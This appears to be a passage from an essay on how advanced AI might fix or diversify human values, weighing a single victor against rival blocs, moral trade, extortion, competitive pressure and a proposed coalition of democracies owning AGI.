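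The fourth assumption is probably the weakest, because governments already decide how closed a community may be. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, while Germany bans home schooling almost entirely. The church would need a tolerant government for a thousand years. Anthropic and OpenAI could also be an obstacle, because they tell their models to be honest with users, but the church could retrain an open-weight model instead.

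Isolation also doesn't stop a community from changing from within. The Amish have lived apart for more than three centuries, and most of their children choose to stay. Yet they have split repeatedly over matters such as telephones and how strictly to shun people who leave. To keep a church's beliefs fixed, AI would have to settle disputes among believers as well as keep outsiders away.

Even if the scenario came true, it would divide countries from within, like the individual cocoons Harari describes, instead of creating a few large blocs. A national government would also find the method hard to copy. It has no larger country to protect it, and it needs scientists, diplomats and officers who understand its rivals, unless AI can do those jobs too.

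### The risk of a single victor

If one bloc won the race to advanced AI and imposed its values everywhere, no rival blocs would remain, but the victor would probably be wrong about something important. The introduction to a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, describes this danger as "baking in errors we can't yet see".

Moorhouse and MacAskill cite factory farming as a possible example of this kind of error. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which would be a moral catastrophe if, as seems likely, chickens feel pain and fear. Many past wrongs ended partly because the victims protested or went on strike. Chickens can't do that, and neither could AI systems designed never to complain.

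A victor's errors would matter less if everyone's values eventually converged on the right answers. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would. Much of today's agreement is about goods such as health and wealth, which help with almost any goal, and that agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of both. They compare moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people might choose different advisers or ignore advice they disliked. Growing differences between countries in the World Values Survey are another reason for doubt.

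Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise. If most people wanted a pleasant, fairly ordinary life and a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both would get almost everything they wanted. Such a moral trade can happen only if both sets of values survive until the bargaining begins, and it would do little for two groups that each wanted their own god worshipped in every galaxy. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from under 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent.

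Variety can also reduce the risk of a worldwide disaster. Suppose four blocs each have an independent 20 percent chance of adopting a disastrous policy. The chance that all four do so is 0.16 percent, whereas a single victor would have a 20 percent chance of imposing it on everyone. People could also copy the blocs that avoided the mistake, or move to them. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

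But the chance that at least one of the four blocs makes the mistake is 59 percent. Variety therefore increases the danger from mistakes that could harm everyone, such as building an AI system that nobody can control. It still protects against mistakes such as a cruel law, where most of the harm stays within one bloc.

The insurance also works only if the blocs differ on the questions where one of them might be wrong. American and Chinese models give similar answers about morals, and both countries have factory farms, so if the world split between them, both blocs could easily make the same mistake. People would also benefit much less from a better bloc elsewhere if their own stopped them from leaving, as East Germany did.

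### Why many powers may be no safer

A world with several powers has more room for AI races and wars, and hostility makes both more dangerous. Such a world also leaves room for extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. If Bob refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he gives in, she has less reason to stop. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if bad outcomes count for more than good ones, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value. They aren't sure any legal system could reliably prevent this.

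Competition may also force groups to give up values that slow them down. Suppose two blocs start equally rich. One spends part of its income on preserving its forests and grows at 2 percent a year, while the other spends everything on expansion and grows at 3 percent. After a century the second is about 2.7 times as rich, and after five centuries about 130 times. The first bloc then has to give up its forests or live at the other's mercy. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that this kind of selection could produce a future nobody would have chosen.

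Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could weaken this pressure. If AI systems can pursue any goal equally well, a bloc that loves forests can expand as fast as its rival and plant them later. That works for values that can be acted on later, but a bloc that refuses to cut down an ancient forest or build a certain weapon still puts itself at a disadvantage now.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes an arrangement between a single victor and open rivalry. The first project to build AGI might improve its systems so fast that it becomes, in effect, a world government. If so, the paper argues, a coalition of democratic governments would be a better owner of the project than a company or a single country, partly because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. The coalition would govern under a temporary agreement and renegotiate it later, as countries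 did with the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began in 1964 under interim rules. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

A coalition of democracies would leave out much of humanity. Forethought argues that this matters less than it seems, because going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from there to all 8 billion is only about an 80-fold increase. But the number of people represented is a crude measure of moral variety. The 100 million might all be wrong about the same thing, and people outside the coalition might notice the mistake when they don't.

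Forethought also warns that excluded countries might cut corners on safety, steal the project's models or attack it. It therefore recommends giving these countries large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. China, presumably one of them, would have to trust a coalition that was about to become far more powerful than itself, and such promises are hard to believe for the reason Fearon gives.

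### Four outcomes

Whether the world has one set of values or many is a separate matter from whether its powers can coordinate, so there are four broad possibilities:

| | Good coordination | Poor coordination |
|---|---|---|
| **One set of values** | A world government or global consensus prevents disasters but may never correct its own mistakes. MacAskill fears this if values become fixed too early. | Countries that agree about morals still race for power. Rendall and colleagues fear a race that needs no moral disagreement. |
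| **Many sets of values** | Blocs keep their own rules and jointly enforce a few limits. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for compromise but fear extortion. The closed church could also survive here. | Hostile blocs race, fight or abandon values that slow them down. Harari fears that competing systems will be unable to act together. |

Better coordination reduces the danger of races and wars whether values are uniform or varied. Uniform values would probably reduce enmity, but they don't guarantee coordination, and they would leave fewer people to notice a shared mistake. Varied values with good coordination therefore look like the safest of the four combinations, provided the common limits cover the dangers that cross borders and little else.

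It may also be the hardest to maintain, because a body strong enough to enforce limits on every bloc might be strong enough to impose its own values. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggests that the economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power and that there may be no good solution. Dai thinks at least one problem of this kind will probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades.
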